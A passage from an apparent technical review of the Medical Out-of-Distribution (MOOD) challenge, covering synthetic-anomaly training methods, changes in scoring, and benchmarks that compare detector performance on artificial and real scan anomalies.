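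- An abdominal scan is much larger and contains several organs, so a detector may need more training scans.

The third explanation now looks weaker than the other two. Frotscher and colleagues found that adding healthy training scans improved results only modestly, and they concluded that the algorithms are the main limit. But they used brain scans, and adding training scans might help more for the abdomen, which is more varied.

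### Can spheres and cubes stand in for the secret test?

A developer who needs to choose quickly between two versions of a detector can't use a secret test set. Zimmerer and colleagues therefore tested whether very simple anomalies would produce the same ranking as the challenge. They made 100 abnormal scans by adding spheres or cubes of random intensity, ran all eight entries on them, and compared the two rankings. For both tasks and both body parts, the rankings had the same winner and shared two of their top three entries.

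They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement across the whole ranking. Two rankings agree on a pair of teams if both put the same team ahead. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Eight teams make 28 pairs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published values of tau.

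| Test set | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, of 28 | Probability that unrelated rankings agree this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image level, brain | 0.357 | 19 | 14% |
| Pixel level, brain | 0.500 | 21 | 5% |
| Image level, abdomen | 0.642 | 23 | 2% |
| Pixel level, abdomen | 1.000 | 28 | Below 0.01% |

The abdominal agreement is strong, and perfect at pixel level, but the brain result at image level could easily be luck. Based on the published scores, the challenge's own brain and abdominal rankings have a tau of about 0.40 at image level and 0.62 at pixel level. The toy cases therefore predicted the abdominal order better than the full brain test did, and the brain order slightly worse than the full abdominal test did.

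The organisers also note that Naval Marimont and Tarroni came second and third after tuning their method only on the supplied toy cases, while the other leading teams had built elaborate test sets of their own. They therefore suggest that a simple toy set could be useful during development, but they do not believe that a detector tuned on toy cases will automatically do well on other anomalies.

Their caution is justified, because results on the toy cases predicted the order of the entries much better than the level of their scores. Naval Marimont and Tarroni measured a pixel-level AP of 0.81 for the brain and 0.57 for the abdomen on the toy cases, but their entry scored only 0.273 and 0.217 on the secret test set. Some of the difference may be because they measured performance on the same cases they had used to set their thresholds, and some because AP depends on the share of abnormal pixels.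 Tan and colleagues made a more varied test set by altering spherical regions of the training scans in five ways, including noise, stretching and reflection. FPI's pixel-level AP on this set was also much higher than in the challenge, at 0.732 for the brain and 0.623 for the abdomen, against 0.449 and 0.394. Its image-level AP was 0.972 and 0.885, only about 0.01 above its challenge scores.

Ranking finished entries also differs from choosing between versions of one entry. Some of the eight entries did badly almost everywhere, and almost any sensible test would rank those last, which raises tau. A developer usually has to choose between much closer candidates. Most of the leading teams also had not tuned on spheres. If everyone did, a good score on spheres would be a weaker guide to performance on other anomalies. Tan and colleagues say they did not use outliers as validation data because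 this would favour models that suit the chosen outliers and could make performance look better than it will be in use. They kept the length of training fixed instead, although they did compare configurations of FPI on their own artificial anomalies.

*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) generalizes the same idea. It randomly splits a small set of normal images into two parts, turns one part into artificial anomalies, and picks the candidate detector that best separates the two. It makes the anomalies either by local cut-and-paste changes or with a diffusion model that needs no further training, so they can be less crude than a sphere. For MOOD-style detectors, the 2020 results support using artificial anomalies to discard weak candidates and catch programming errors, but the results are too few, and too inconsistent for the brain, to support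 using such anomalies to choose between two good detectors.

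## Later challenge editions and training on artificial anomalies

FPI, which won both tasks in 2020, was trained on artificial anomalies. The winners in 2021 and 2022 also used artificial anomalies, but more varied ones. For every edition after 2020, the organisers' design documents and the teams' papers give rankings but almost no scores, so the winning margins are hard to determine.

### Teaching a network to find pasted patches

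The training needs only normal scans. A program picks a region in one scan, takes a block of the same size from another scan (the foreign patch), and blends the two voxel by voxel:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · x_fp

Here x is the original intensity, x_fp is the intensity of the foreign patch, and α is the patch's weight. Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023), in *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, draw α at random between 0.3 and 1, so that some anomalies are obvious and others faint.

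Suppose a voxel has an intensity of 0.40 and the patch has 0.80 at that position. With α = 0.3, the blended voxel is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52. With α = 1, the patch replaces the original and the voxel becomes 0.80. If the patch had 0.42 instead, α = 0.3 would barely change the voxel, to 0.406, but the training label would still be 0.3.

The network receives only the blended scan and has to output α at every voxel, with 0 outside the patch. It can't work this out from one voxel alone, because an intensity of 0.52 could be the blend above, an equal mix of 0.44 and 0.60, or ordinary tissue. It has to compare each voxel with its surroundings. Looking for unusual texture helps little, because the patch is normal tissue too. At α = 1 the only thing wrong is the tissue's location, and at lower values two anatomies overlap. The hope is that a network trained to detect such mismatches will also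 detect a tumour.

Naval Marimont and Tarroni train with binary cross-entropy, where f is the network's output at a voxel:

L = −α · log f − (1 − α) · log(1 − f)

The loss is smallest when f = α. For α = 0.3, it is 0.61 at an output of 0.3 and 1.64 at an output of 0.9, so the loss penalises the network for scoring a faint anomaly as a strong one.

On a new scan, the output f is already a voxel-level OOD score. For the image-level score the 2022 team averages the 100 highest outputs, where M is the set of those voxels:

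s(x) = (1/100) · Σ f(xᵢ), over the voxels i in M

Averaging only the 100 highest voxel scores avoids diluting the scores of a small lesion across the whole scan. A brain scan in the challenge has about 16.8 million voxels. If the network outputs 1 on a lesion of 10,000 voxels and 0 everywhere else, the average over the whole scan is 0.0006, while the average of the top 100 is 1. But a normal scan also gets the maximum score if the network wrongly outputs 1 on 100 voxels, which would fit in a cube five voxels across.

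### From square patches to irregular shapes

FPI used square patches and a network that processed scans slice by slice. Cho, Kang and Park won the 2021 challenge with a 3D network, which can detect mismatches between neighbouring slices as well as within a slice. They also altered each patch before pasting it. Naval Marimont and Tarroni copied this step, adding random noise, shifting the brightness and rotating the patch.

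The 2021 proceedings, *Biomedical Image Registration, Domain Generalisation and Out-of-Distribution Analysis* (Aubreville, Zimmerer and Heinrich, 2022), contain the winning paper and four others from the challenge. One of those four is by Tan, Hou and colleagues, who had developed FPI. The volume does not list the placings of the four teams.

The test also changed in 2021. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2022* (Zimmerer, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers added new artificial anomalies and put more weight on clinically relevant types that the 2020 entries had handled badly. It also reports that the 2021 entries performed more similarly to each other and did better on medical conditions, but that overall performance was still far from medically relevant. Because both the test scans and the entries changed, the improvement does not show how much the methods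 had progressed.

A patch blended into an image at a fixed weight leaves a step in brightness along its border. A network can learn to detect this step instead of the patch's contents, and it may then miss lesions with soft borders. Developers have tried several ways to hide the border. Poisson image interpolation adjusts the patch so that its intensities meet those of the surrounding image. *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021), by Schlüter, Tan and colleagues, builds on this by restricting where patches may go and altering them further.

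Baugh, Tan and colleagues compared these kinds of artificial anomaly in *nnOOD* (2022), using a public collection of chest X-rays with real diseases. Training on patches from FPI or a similar method, CutPaste, did not seem to help the network find disease, although FPI had won the 2020 challenge and shown a modest advantage on CT lesions. Training on seamlessly blended patches helped more. Absolute scores were low, partly because the reference boxes around the diseases are inexact, but the comparison suggests that the seam affects detection of real disease too.

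Naval Marimont and Tarroni's 2020 entry often missed anomalies with near-normal brightness. For 2022, they switched to training on synthetic anomalies, which they modified in two ways.

The first change was to the shape of the artificial anomalies. They simulated a round brush that starts at the centre of an empty block and moves at random while growing and shrinking. Every voxel it touches becomes part of the shape. They made 300 such shapes, stretched and rotated them at random during training, and mixed them with boxes and spheres.

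They also blurred the edge of each shape before blending, so that the weight rises gradually from 0 outside the anomaly to α at its centre. Suppose the original tissue is a uniform 0.40, the patch a uniform 0.80, and α is 0.6. With a hard edge, the intensity jumps from 0.40 to 0.64 between two neighbouring voxels. If the weight instead passes through 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, the intensity rises in four steps of 0.06. The team preferred this to Poisson blending because it is simpler and needs less computation, but did not test the two against each other.

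### What the 2022 team's own tests found

Because the challenge gives so little feedback, Naval Marimont and Tarroni needed their own test set to compare versions of their method. They held back a fifth of the abdominal scans and built a set with 50 normal scans and 210 abnormal ones. Of the abnormal scans, 150 had artificial anomalies of the types Tan and colleagues used, such as noise, deformations and reflections. The other 60 had noise with smoothed edges. All scores below are voxel-level AP.

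| Anomalies used in training | Test scans | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, hard edges | 200 (no smoothed anomalies) | 0.845 |
| Boxes, hard edges | All 260 | 0.740 |
| Boxes, hard and smoothed edges | All 260 | 0.681 |
| Varied shapes, hard edges | All 260 | 0.817 |
| Varied shapes, hard and smoothed edges | All 260 | 0.721 |
| Ensemble of the two varied-shape networks | All 260 | 0.881 |
| Larger anomalies, hard edges | All 260 | 0.874 |
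| Larger anomalies, smoothed edges | All 260 | 0.894 |
| Larger anomalies, ensemble | All 260 | 0.940 |

The first two rows describe the same trained network. Its AP fell by 0.105 when the team added the 60 smoothed scans to the test. The team concludes that the network had been relying on sharp edges to find anomalies. This is probably right, since the added scans contain the same kinds of noise as some of the original ones but differ at the border. A change in the chance level cannot explain the drop, because adding abnormal scans should raise the share of abnormal voxels, which alone would push AP up. But smoothing also makes the outer part of an anomaly fainter, and faint voxels are harder to detect even for a network that doesn't rely on sharp edges. Separate scores for hard-edged and smoothed noise would have been more informative than one pooled figure.

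The remedy of also training on smoothed edges at first lowered the pooled AP, from 0.740 to 0.681 with boxes and from 0.817 to 0.721 with varied shapes. On individual scans, the box-trained network that had also learned from smoothed edges did worse on hard-edged anomalies but better on the more difficult ones. Most of the abnormal test scans did not have smoothed edges, so a network that gave up some accuracy on sharp borders was likely to score lower overall.

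The ensemble of the two networks reached 0.881, against 0.817 for the better of the two alone. The team attributes the gain to pairing hard with smoothed edges. That may be right, but ensembles often improve results even when their members are trained in the same way. The team does not report the natural control, an ensemble of two networks both trained with hard edges.

Varied shapes have the clearest support in these tests. They raised AP by 0.077 with hard edges and by 0.040 with mixed edges.

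The team made its last improvement after noticing that its networks handled large anomalies badly. It enlarged the training patches from 64 to 128 voxels per side and increased the overlap between the blocks in which the network processes a scan from a quarter to a half. AP rose to 0.940, but the team changed both settings together, so the contribution of each is unknown. The figure is also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose these settings after studying errors on the same scans and had smoothed the test anomalies with the same procedure as the training anomalies.

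The secret test set was a better check. The team submitted an ensemble of ten networks, half of them trained with smoothed edges, and ranked first on both body parts at image level. At pixel level it ranked first on the abdomen and fourth on the brain. These results put it first overall.

Naval Marimont and Tarroni suggest that the brain result was worse because they had tuned their settings only on abdominal scans. This is plausible. The reverse happened in 2020, when most teams had developed on brain scans and struggled with the abdomen. In both years the entries did worse on the body part their developers had not worked on, so it is hard to claim that one approach suits any scan. A combined first place hides this kind of gap, so anyone choosing a detector for brain MRI should look only at the brain ranking.

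Another drawback they mention, which no ranking measures, is that a network trained on artificial anomalies maps suspicious voxels without indicating why they are suspicious. A reconstruction-based detector, by contrast, can show a clinician its estimate of what a healthy scan would look like.

### Scoring objects instead of voxels

In 2023 the organisers replaced AP with an object-counting measure for ranking the pixel-level task. They kept the new measure in 2024, and *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* (Zimmerer, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The image-level task still uses AP.

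A detector's voxel scores first have to become a yes-or-no map. Teams can submit such a map directly, or let the organisers choose the threshold that works best on a set of toy cases. Software then groups touching voxels into objects, and discards any that are less than half the size of the smallest real anomaly in the test set or more than twice the size of the largest. A predicted object counts as a true positive (TP) if it meets two conditions:

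- Its centre of mass lies within the convex hull of a real anomaly, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses it.
- Its volume is between half and twice that of the anomaly.

Every unmatched prediction is a false positive (FP) and every undetected anomaly a false negative (FN). The score combines the counts over the whole dataset:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

The organisers objected to AP mainly because large anomalies dominate it. Suppose a test set contains one anomaly of 100,000 voxels and nine of 1,000 voxels each. A detector that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the rest finds 92% of the abnormal voxels, so its AP is at least about 0.92. Counted by object, it has one true positive and nine false negatives, which gives an F1 of 2/11, or 0.18. F1 better reflects the detector's usefulness to a physician who needs to know about all ten anomalies.

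The new measure is strict in other ways. If a detector marks the right place but outlines only 40% of the anomaly's volume, it receives a false positive and a false negative, which is a worse result than if it had marked nothing. If it outlines the anomaly in two separate pieces, each slightly under half the volume, it receives two false positives and a false negative. The organisers chose these rules because they found them better than the usual measure of overlap at reflecting whether a detection is worth showing to a physician. An expert radiologist considered the approach reasonable.

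F1 also depends on a single threshold, unlike AP. For teams that submit continuous scores, that threshold comes from toy cases similar to the ones supplied to them, so a detector can rank lower because it scores simple toy anomalies on a different scale from the real test cases. This is fair to test, since a hospital would also have to set a threshold in advance, but pixel-level results from before and after 2023 therefore measure different abilities.

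The organisers' rule for missing outputs looks like a mistake. If a detector returns no output for a scan, they assign it zero true positives, false positives and false negatives, and they compare this to an empty prediction. But an empty prediction on an abnormal scan should produce a false negative for every anomaly in it. Taken literally, the rule lets a detector that crashes on an abnormal scan score better than one that runs and finds nothing.

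The 2024 test sets have the same number of scans as the 2020 sets, although the organisers had renewed some of the artificial anomalies. The share of abnormal scans is still secret. The organisers expected about 70 registrations and ten submissions per task. A team now had to publish its code to be eligible to win.

### Winners and missing results from 2023 onwards

IDEA Lab (2023), a research group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, announced that its members had won the 2023 challenge. Johanna Müller and Matthew Baugh, competing as "SubmitSomething", won in 2024, their second win in a row, according to *Team wins awards at MICCAI 2024* (2024) by NHR@FAU, the university's computing centre. They also received a prize covering five years of the challenge. Neither announcement gives scores or other teams' places.

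Their method is also uncertain. NHR@FAU refers readers to a paper by Baugh without giving its title. It is probably *Many tasks make light work* (2023), which trains a detector on several kinds of artificial anomaly at once. Müller and Baugh had also both worked on the *nnOOD* comparison. Their entries very likely used training on artificial anomalies, but no published description of the entries confirms this.

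| Edition | Winner | Winning method | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Tan and colleagues | Foreign patches in 2D slices | First edition |
| 2021 | Cho, Kang and Park | Altered foreign patches in 3D | New artificial anomalies, more of them clinically relevant |
| 2022 | Naval Marimont and Tarroni | Random shapes and smoothed edges in 3D | Same categories, some anomalies renewed |
| 2023 | Müller and Baugh | Unconfirmed | Pixel-level task scored by objects |
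| 2024 | Müller and Baugh | Unconfirmed | Object scoring kept, artificial anomalies refined |

Another 2023 entry is better documented, although its ranking is unknown. In *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023) combined two detectors. One looks for a spike in the scan's intensity histogram, which an object of uniform brightness produces. This detector was designed for the challenge's toy cases and found them.

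Scans that pass this check go to a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from normal images. The detector adds noise to each slice, uses the network to remove it, and compares the result with the original. The amount of noise is moderate because the network would reproduce the anomaly if there were too little, but would distort healthy anatomy and take too long if there were too much.

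Huijben and colleagues tested this detector on normal scans that they had altered in five ways. It readily detected blurring and uneven brightness, and it correctly classified all the unaltered brain scans and 96% of the abdominal ones as normal. It did much worse on deformed anatomy, swapped patches and black slices. They attribute the poor results on deformations and swaps to a lack of anatomical awareness in the model, which works on single slices, and recommend 3D models. The detector may miss black slices because it heavily blurs its comparison map before applying a threshold, which largely erases faults only one to seven voxels thick.

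Swapped patches are close to what FPI and its successors train on, so a network trained that way should detect them much more easily. This may partly explain why synthetic-anomaly training has done so well in a challenge whose anomalies are mostly artificial. Entrants had also seen it win in 2020, and many teams then adopted it, which contributed to its later victories. Naval Marimont and Tarroni acknowledge that the challenge ranking is their detector's only quantitative comparison with other leading methods.

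The organisers still describe current performance as "not medically relevant" in the public summary of *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024*, four editions after the first. They planned a dedicated report on the 2024 results only if progress was extraordinary, and no such report seems to have appeared.

MICCAI scheduled a session for a 2025 edition of the challenge at its conference in Daejeon, South Korea, that September. No ranking or winner appears to have been published, and it is unclear whether the challenge ran in 2026.

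## Retesting on real scans: what artificial corruptions fail to measure

A detector with no neural network placed second in the image-level task of the 2022 MOOD challenge. It counts how often each intensity occurs in a scan and compares the counts with those from its training scans. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Frolova, Vasiliuk et al., 2022), which introduced the detector, also tested it on real scans from other sources. It was almost perfect there, while the paper's version of the challenge-winning approach was often no better than chance. This supports the complaint that artificial anomalies reward the wrong detectors. It also casts some doubt on the real test sets, because the detector did so well on them using only intensity counts, which contain no information about anatomy.

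### A detector that only counts intensities

The method first resamples every scan to voxels of 1 × 1 × 1.5 mm. It then clips the intensities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearer limit. For CT, the range is −1350 to 300 Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1000. MRI has no fixed scale, so the limits are the 1st and 99th percentiles. The method then rescales the intensities to run from 0 to 1, divides that range into 150 bins, and records the share of voxels in each. For CT, each bin is 11 Hounsfield units wide.

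The 150 shares form a vector e(x). With μ the mean vector of the training scans and S their covariance matrix, the OOD score is:

s(x) = (e(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues, computed with a single class and on a histogram instead of network features. Changes in bins that barely vary across the training data therefore raise the score most. For example, one bin might usually hold 2% of the voxels, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and another 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a new scan had 0.5 points more than usual in both bins, and the bins varied independently, the first would add 25 to the score and the second only 0.06.

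Frolova and colleagues chose histograms because earlier work had found that the first layers of a segmentation network hold the most information about where a scan came from. They computed the histograms from the image itself, one step before those layers. A histogram ignores position, so randomly rearranging all the voxels of a brain would leave it unchanged.

The method separated normal from abnormal scans perfectly on the challenge's toy cases, so the team submitted the default version without further tuning. It came second, behind a network trained on synthetic anomalies. Such a simple method probably ranked this high because many of the challenge's anomalies changed the overall distribution of intensities, but it is hard to be sure without scores by category for that edition.

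### Nine real test sets and two artificial ones

Frolova and colleagues then built a public benchmark with a task model for each type of scan. One network outlines lung nodules, and its ID set contains 883 chest CT scans. The other outlines vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance, and its ID set contains 239 contrast-enhanced brain MRI scans. The benchmark uses four-fifths of the CT scans and two-thirds of the MRI scans for training.

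The real OOD sets come from nine other collections. For the two artificial sets, the team altered each ID test scan in one of six ways: changing the contrast, shuffling voxels or adding noise in one region, dropping slices, blurring, or stretching the anatomy. The table gives AUROC. "Softmax" is the maximum-probability baseline, averaged over voxels. "SVD" is a feature-based detector that condenses the task model's features by singular value decomposition, then measures the distance to the nearest training scan.

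| OOD set | Scans | Main difference | Histogram | SVD | Ensemble | Softmax | Challenge approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer500 (CT) | 841 | Scanner | 0.994 | 0.592 | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| CT-ICH (CT) | 75 | Head instead of chest | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.646 | 0.537 |
| LiTS (CT) | 201 | Abdomen instead of chest | 0.994 | 0.883 | 0.584 | 0.407 | 0.453 |
| Medseg9 (CT) | 9 | COVID-19 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.732 |
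| MIDRC (CT) | 111 | COVID-19 | 0.996 | 0.702 | 0.889 | 0.797 | 0.372 |
| NSCLC (CT) | 415 | Another form of lung cancer | 0.992 | 0.778 | 0.915 | 0.686 | 0.410 |
| Altered CT | About 177 | Artificial | 0.996 | 0.756 | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| CC359 (MRI) | 359 | Healthy people, other scanners | 1.00 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 0.363 | 0.975 |
| CrossMoDA (MRI) | 105 | Scanner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.797 | 0.755 | 1.00 |
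| EGD (MRI) | 262 | A different brain tumour | 1.00 | 0.933 | 0.465 | 0.364 | 0.969 |
| Altered MRI | About 80 | Artificial | 0.995 | 0.799 | 0.549 | 0.478 | 0.909 |
| Average | | | 0.997 | 0.847 | 0.703 | 0.575 | 0.705 |

The challenge approach averaged 0.963 on MRI but only 0.557 on CT. Its best CT result was on the artificial set. On the six real CT sets it averaged 0.52, close to chance, and it rated the COVID-19 scans from MIDRC as more normal than the ID scans. On MRI, it did worse on the artificial set than on the real ones. Testing only on artificial data would therefore have overstated its performance on lung CT and slightly understated it on brain MRI.

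Frolova and colleagues take the CT result as evidence that the challenge steers developers towards the alterations its organisers chose. That reading is reasonable, but the scores come from the team's reimplementation, not the submitted network.

### The revised benchmark

The same four researchers returned to the question in 2023 in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*. They dropped one CT collection, merged the two COVID-19 sets, and replaced the mixed artificial sets with separate ones. Three of the new MRI sets imitate faults that real scanners produce. One adds the stripes caused by stray points in the raw signal (k-space), another lowers the resolution along one axis, and the third simulates patient movement.

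The study compared six existing detectors with two versions of the histogram method, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other using the distance to the nearest training histogram. G-ODIN is a relative of ODIN that changes the network's output layer and needs no OOD images for tuning. "Volume", a deliberately crude baseline, flags a scan if the task model outlines an unusually large or small volume. The study left out reconstruction-based detectors because they had done badly in the challenge and in other studies.

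Their main measure is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, with ID scans as the positive class. The threshold keeps 95% of the ID scans, and the table shows the share of OOD scans that pass as normal at that threshold. Random scoring would give 0.95. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| OOD set | Histogram, nearest | Histogram, Mahalanobis | SVD | Challenge approach | G-ODIN | Dropout | Ensemble | Entropy | Volume |
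|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| CT: liver | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| CT: COVID-19 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| CT: scanner | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| CT: stretched anatomy (artificial) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
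| CT: local noise (artificial) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| MRI: glioblastoma | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| MRI: healthy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| MRI: scanner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| MRI: k-space stripes (artificial) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
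| MRI: low resolution (artificial) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| MRI: motion (artificial) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MRI: local noise (artificial) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Average, 7 real sets | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Average, 6 artificial sets | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

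The same four detectors lead on both the real and the artificial sets, and the two averages put 28 of the 36 pairs of detectors in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.56). The artificial tests therefore separated strong detectors from weak ones, but they were less reliable for ranking detectors within each group. They were especially misleading for G-ODIN, which missed 40% of the real OOD scans and 79% of the artificial ones.

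On CT, the top-ranked detector depends on whether the artificial sets are included. The challenge approach has the lowest average over all six CT sets, at 0.36. Without the two artificial sets, SVD has the lowest average, at 0.44, and the challenge approach and the nearest-histogram method both average 0.48. No detector is good enough for routine use on lung CT, since even the best one misses 73% of scans from unfamiliar scanners.

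The researchers also checked whether the detectors merely pick up simple features. For each detector, they noted which of the 13 test sets were harder than its average, then compared this pattern with those of the two simple baselines using the Fechner coefficient. This is the number of test sets on which two patterns agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by 13.

| Detector | Agreement with nearest histogram | Agreement with volume |
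|---|---|---|
| Histogram, Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| SVD | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Challenge approach | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| G-ODIN | −0.08 | 0.38 |
| Dropout | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | −0.23 | 0.23 |

They conclude that most detectors do not rely on trivial features, but that SVD may depend on the outlined volume. The evidence is weak. A coefficient of 0.54 means agreement on 10 of 13 test sets and 0.38 means agreement on 9, so SVD differs from the challenge approach and G-ODIN by only one test set. The coefficient also only compares which test sets are hard, and two detectors could perform poorly on the same sets for different reasons.

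### Training resemblance, shortcuts and severity

The challenge approach scored highest on local noise in both CT and MRI. This test blurs a random box in the scan, changes its contrast or fills it with noise, which is close to what the network learned to find. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* objects that the noise test "is not supported by any medical imaging process", so success on it has no clinical value. The objection is sound for a box of noise, which no scanner produces, but not for k-space stripes or motion, which are modelled on real faults. The challenge approach missed 88% of the scans altered with stripes and 73% of those altered with motion, so these artificial tests would have exposed its weakness.

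Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, measured more directly how much the resemblance between training and test faults matters. Their task model uses a depth sensor in a robot's needle to estimate the needle's distance from the retina. They trained one detector to recognise four artificial faults: noise, smoothing, shifts and intensity changes. A second detector used only good scans and the Mahalanobis distance between network features. The two protected the distance estimates equally well on a mixture of eight artificial faults that included the four from training. On the four new faults alone, the first detector did worse than the second, most clearly on zoomed scans and on scans with a rectangle pasted in.

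A sharp border or an odd brightness can also make an artificial anomaly easy to detect. The 2022 winners' own experiments had shown the border effect. The toy cases of the MOOD challenge are an extreme example of the brightness effect. The histogram check of Huijben and colleagues flags any intensity whose count exceeds the training mean by more than four standard deviations. In one toy scan, it found the inserted sphere from a single peak at an intensity of 0.24, which a tumour with varied brightness would not produce.

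Researchers still dispute whether learned detectors beat simple brightness on real lesions. *MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation protocol for brain MRI, retested the claim that thresholding raw intensity rivals them. It made every method mark the same total volume and measured the overlap with the true lesions by the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. At 20 cm³, the reconstruction-based models beat T2-weighted MRI brightness by 0.44 to 0.46, and another learned detector beat it by about 0.10. But the brightness of FLAIR, a type of MRI that the models never received, ranked voxels better than the reconstruction-based models did when the AUROC was averaged over patients, though not when the voxels of all patients were pooled. FLAIR brightness never beat those models in Dice score, but it beat the other learned detector on every measure. Whether the claim holds therefore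 depends on the metric, the type of MRI and the detector.

Severity affects the ranking too. In the revised benchmark, the researchers graded distortions by eye from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (heavy). The histogram method already detected level 1, while the uncertainty-based detectors only began to work at level 3. The challenge approach found noise and stretched anatomy almost perfectly at every level but failed on motion and k-space stripes. A benchmark with only heavy distortions would make the weaker detectors look better than they are. Recent benchmarks still use strong distortions. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), for example, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to normalised images, which is half the full range if intensities run from 0 to 1.

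Very mild distortions cause the opposite problem, since a detector that misses them may have done no harm. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, therefore score a detector by the damage it lets through, which they call the expected performance drop:

EPD = average over OOD scans of (S₀ − S(x)) · a(x)

Here S₀ is the task model's average Dice score on ID scans, S(x) is its score on scan x, and a(x) is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it rejects it. The threshold again keeps 95% of the ID scans, so a detector cannot score well by rejecting everything. On slightly distorted scans, AUROC was only 0.5 to 0.6, close to chance, but the performance drop was near zero because the task model still outlined its target correctly.

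### Do results on artificial faults predict results on real ones?

Jungo and colleagues also assembled 258 recordings with real faults, taken from a pig's eye, and 258 good ones. On these, the detector trained on artificial faults did clearly worse than the Mahalanobis detector, although the two had been level on the artificial mixture. A simple signal-to-noise ratio had been worse than using no detector on the artificial faults, but did better on the real ones. Jungo and colleagues suspect that this is partly a selection effect, because people picked the faulty recordings by eye and may have chosen those with obviously poor signal. Even so, this is the most direct comparison of artificial and real faults in medical imaging, and the detectors ranked differently on the two.

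The best evidence in favor of testing on artificial corruptions comes from street scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models trained on ordinary driving images on both artificial corruptions and photographs from real adverse conditions. Average performance on the artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with performance on the real photographs, and performance on the worst artificial corruption correlated even more strongly. The paper concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones.

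That conclusion is about how well a task model copes with bad images, not how well a detector flags them. A robust model may handle both artificial and real blur because it relies on shapes, but a detector trained on artificial blur may have learned only to recognize traces of the blurring software. The driving result also depends on averaging over many corruptions, whereas a medical test set often contains only a few. No one appears to have published the equivalent medical study, which would score many OOD detectors on matched artificial and real acquisition faults.

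In the July 2026 paper *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation*, a detector that reconstructs a healthy version of each scan did well on real brain tumours and strokes but struggled with a small artificial organ inserted into abdominal CT scans from the MOOD challenge. An artificial test can evidently be harder than a real one, contrary to the usual worry that artificial tests are easier. But the body part, scan type and anomaly size also differed between the tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using artificial anomalies.

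### The case for the challenge methods

Zimmerer and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They noted that the leading 2020 methods also did well on natural anomalies, but this is limited evidence because the test set contained only a few and the organisers published no separate ranking for them. They added that later papers successfully extended several of the methods to other medical datasets. This is stronger evidence, although FPI, for example, had only a modest advantage on real CT lesions.

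The critics' own table provides better support. On the real CT sets, the challenge approach had the lowest miss rate of any detector for COVID-19 and for new scanners. It also had the smallest performance drop of the seven detectors. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that the lung model lost an average of 0.38 in Dice score on OOD scans without a detector. The challenge approach cut this loss to 0.15, compared with 0.16 for the histogram and SVD methods. It had ranked second to last by AUROC, so it evidently caught the scans that reduced the model's accuracy most, although one of the five test sets behind the average was artificial.

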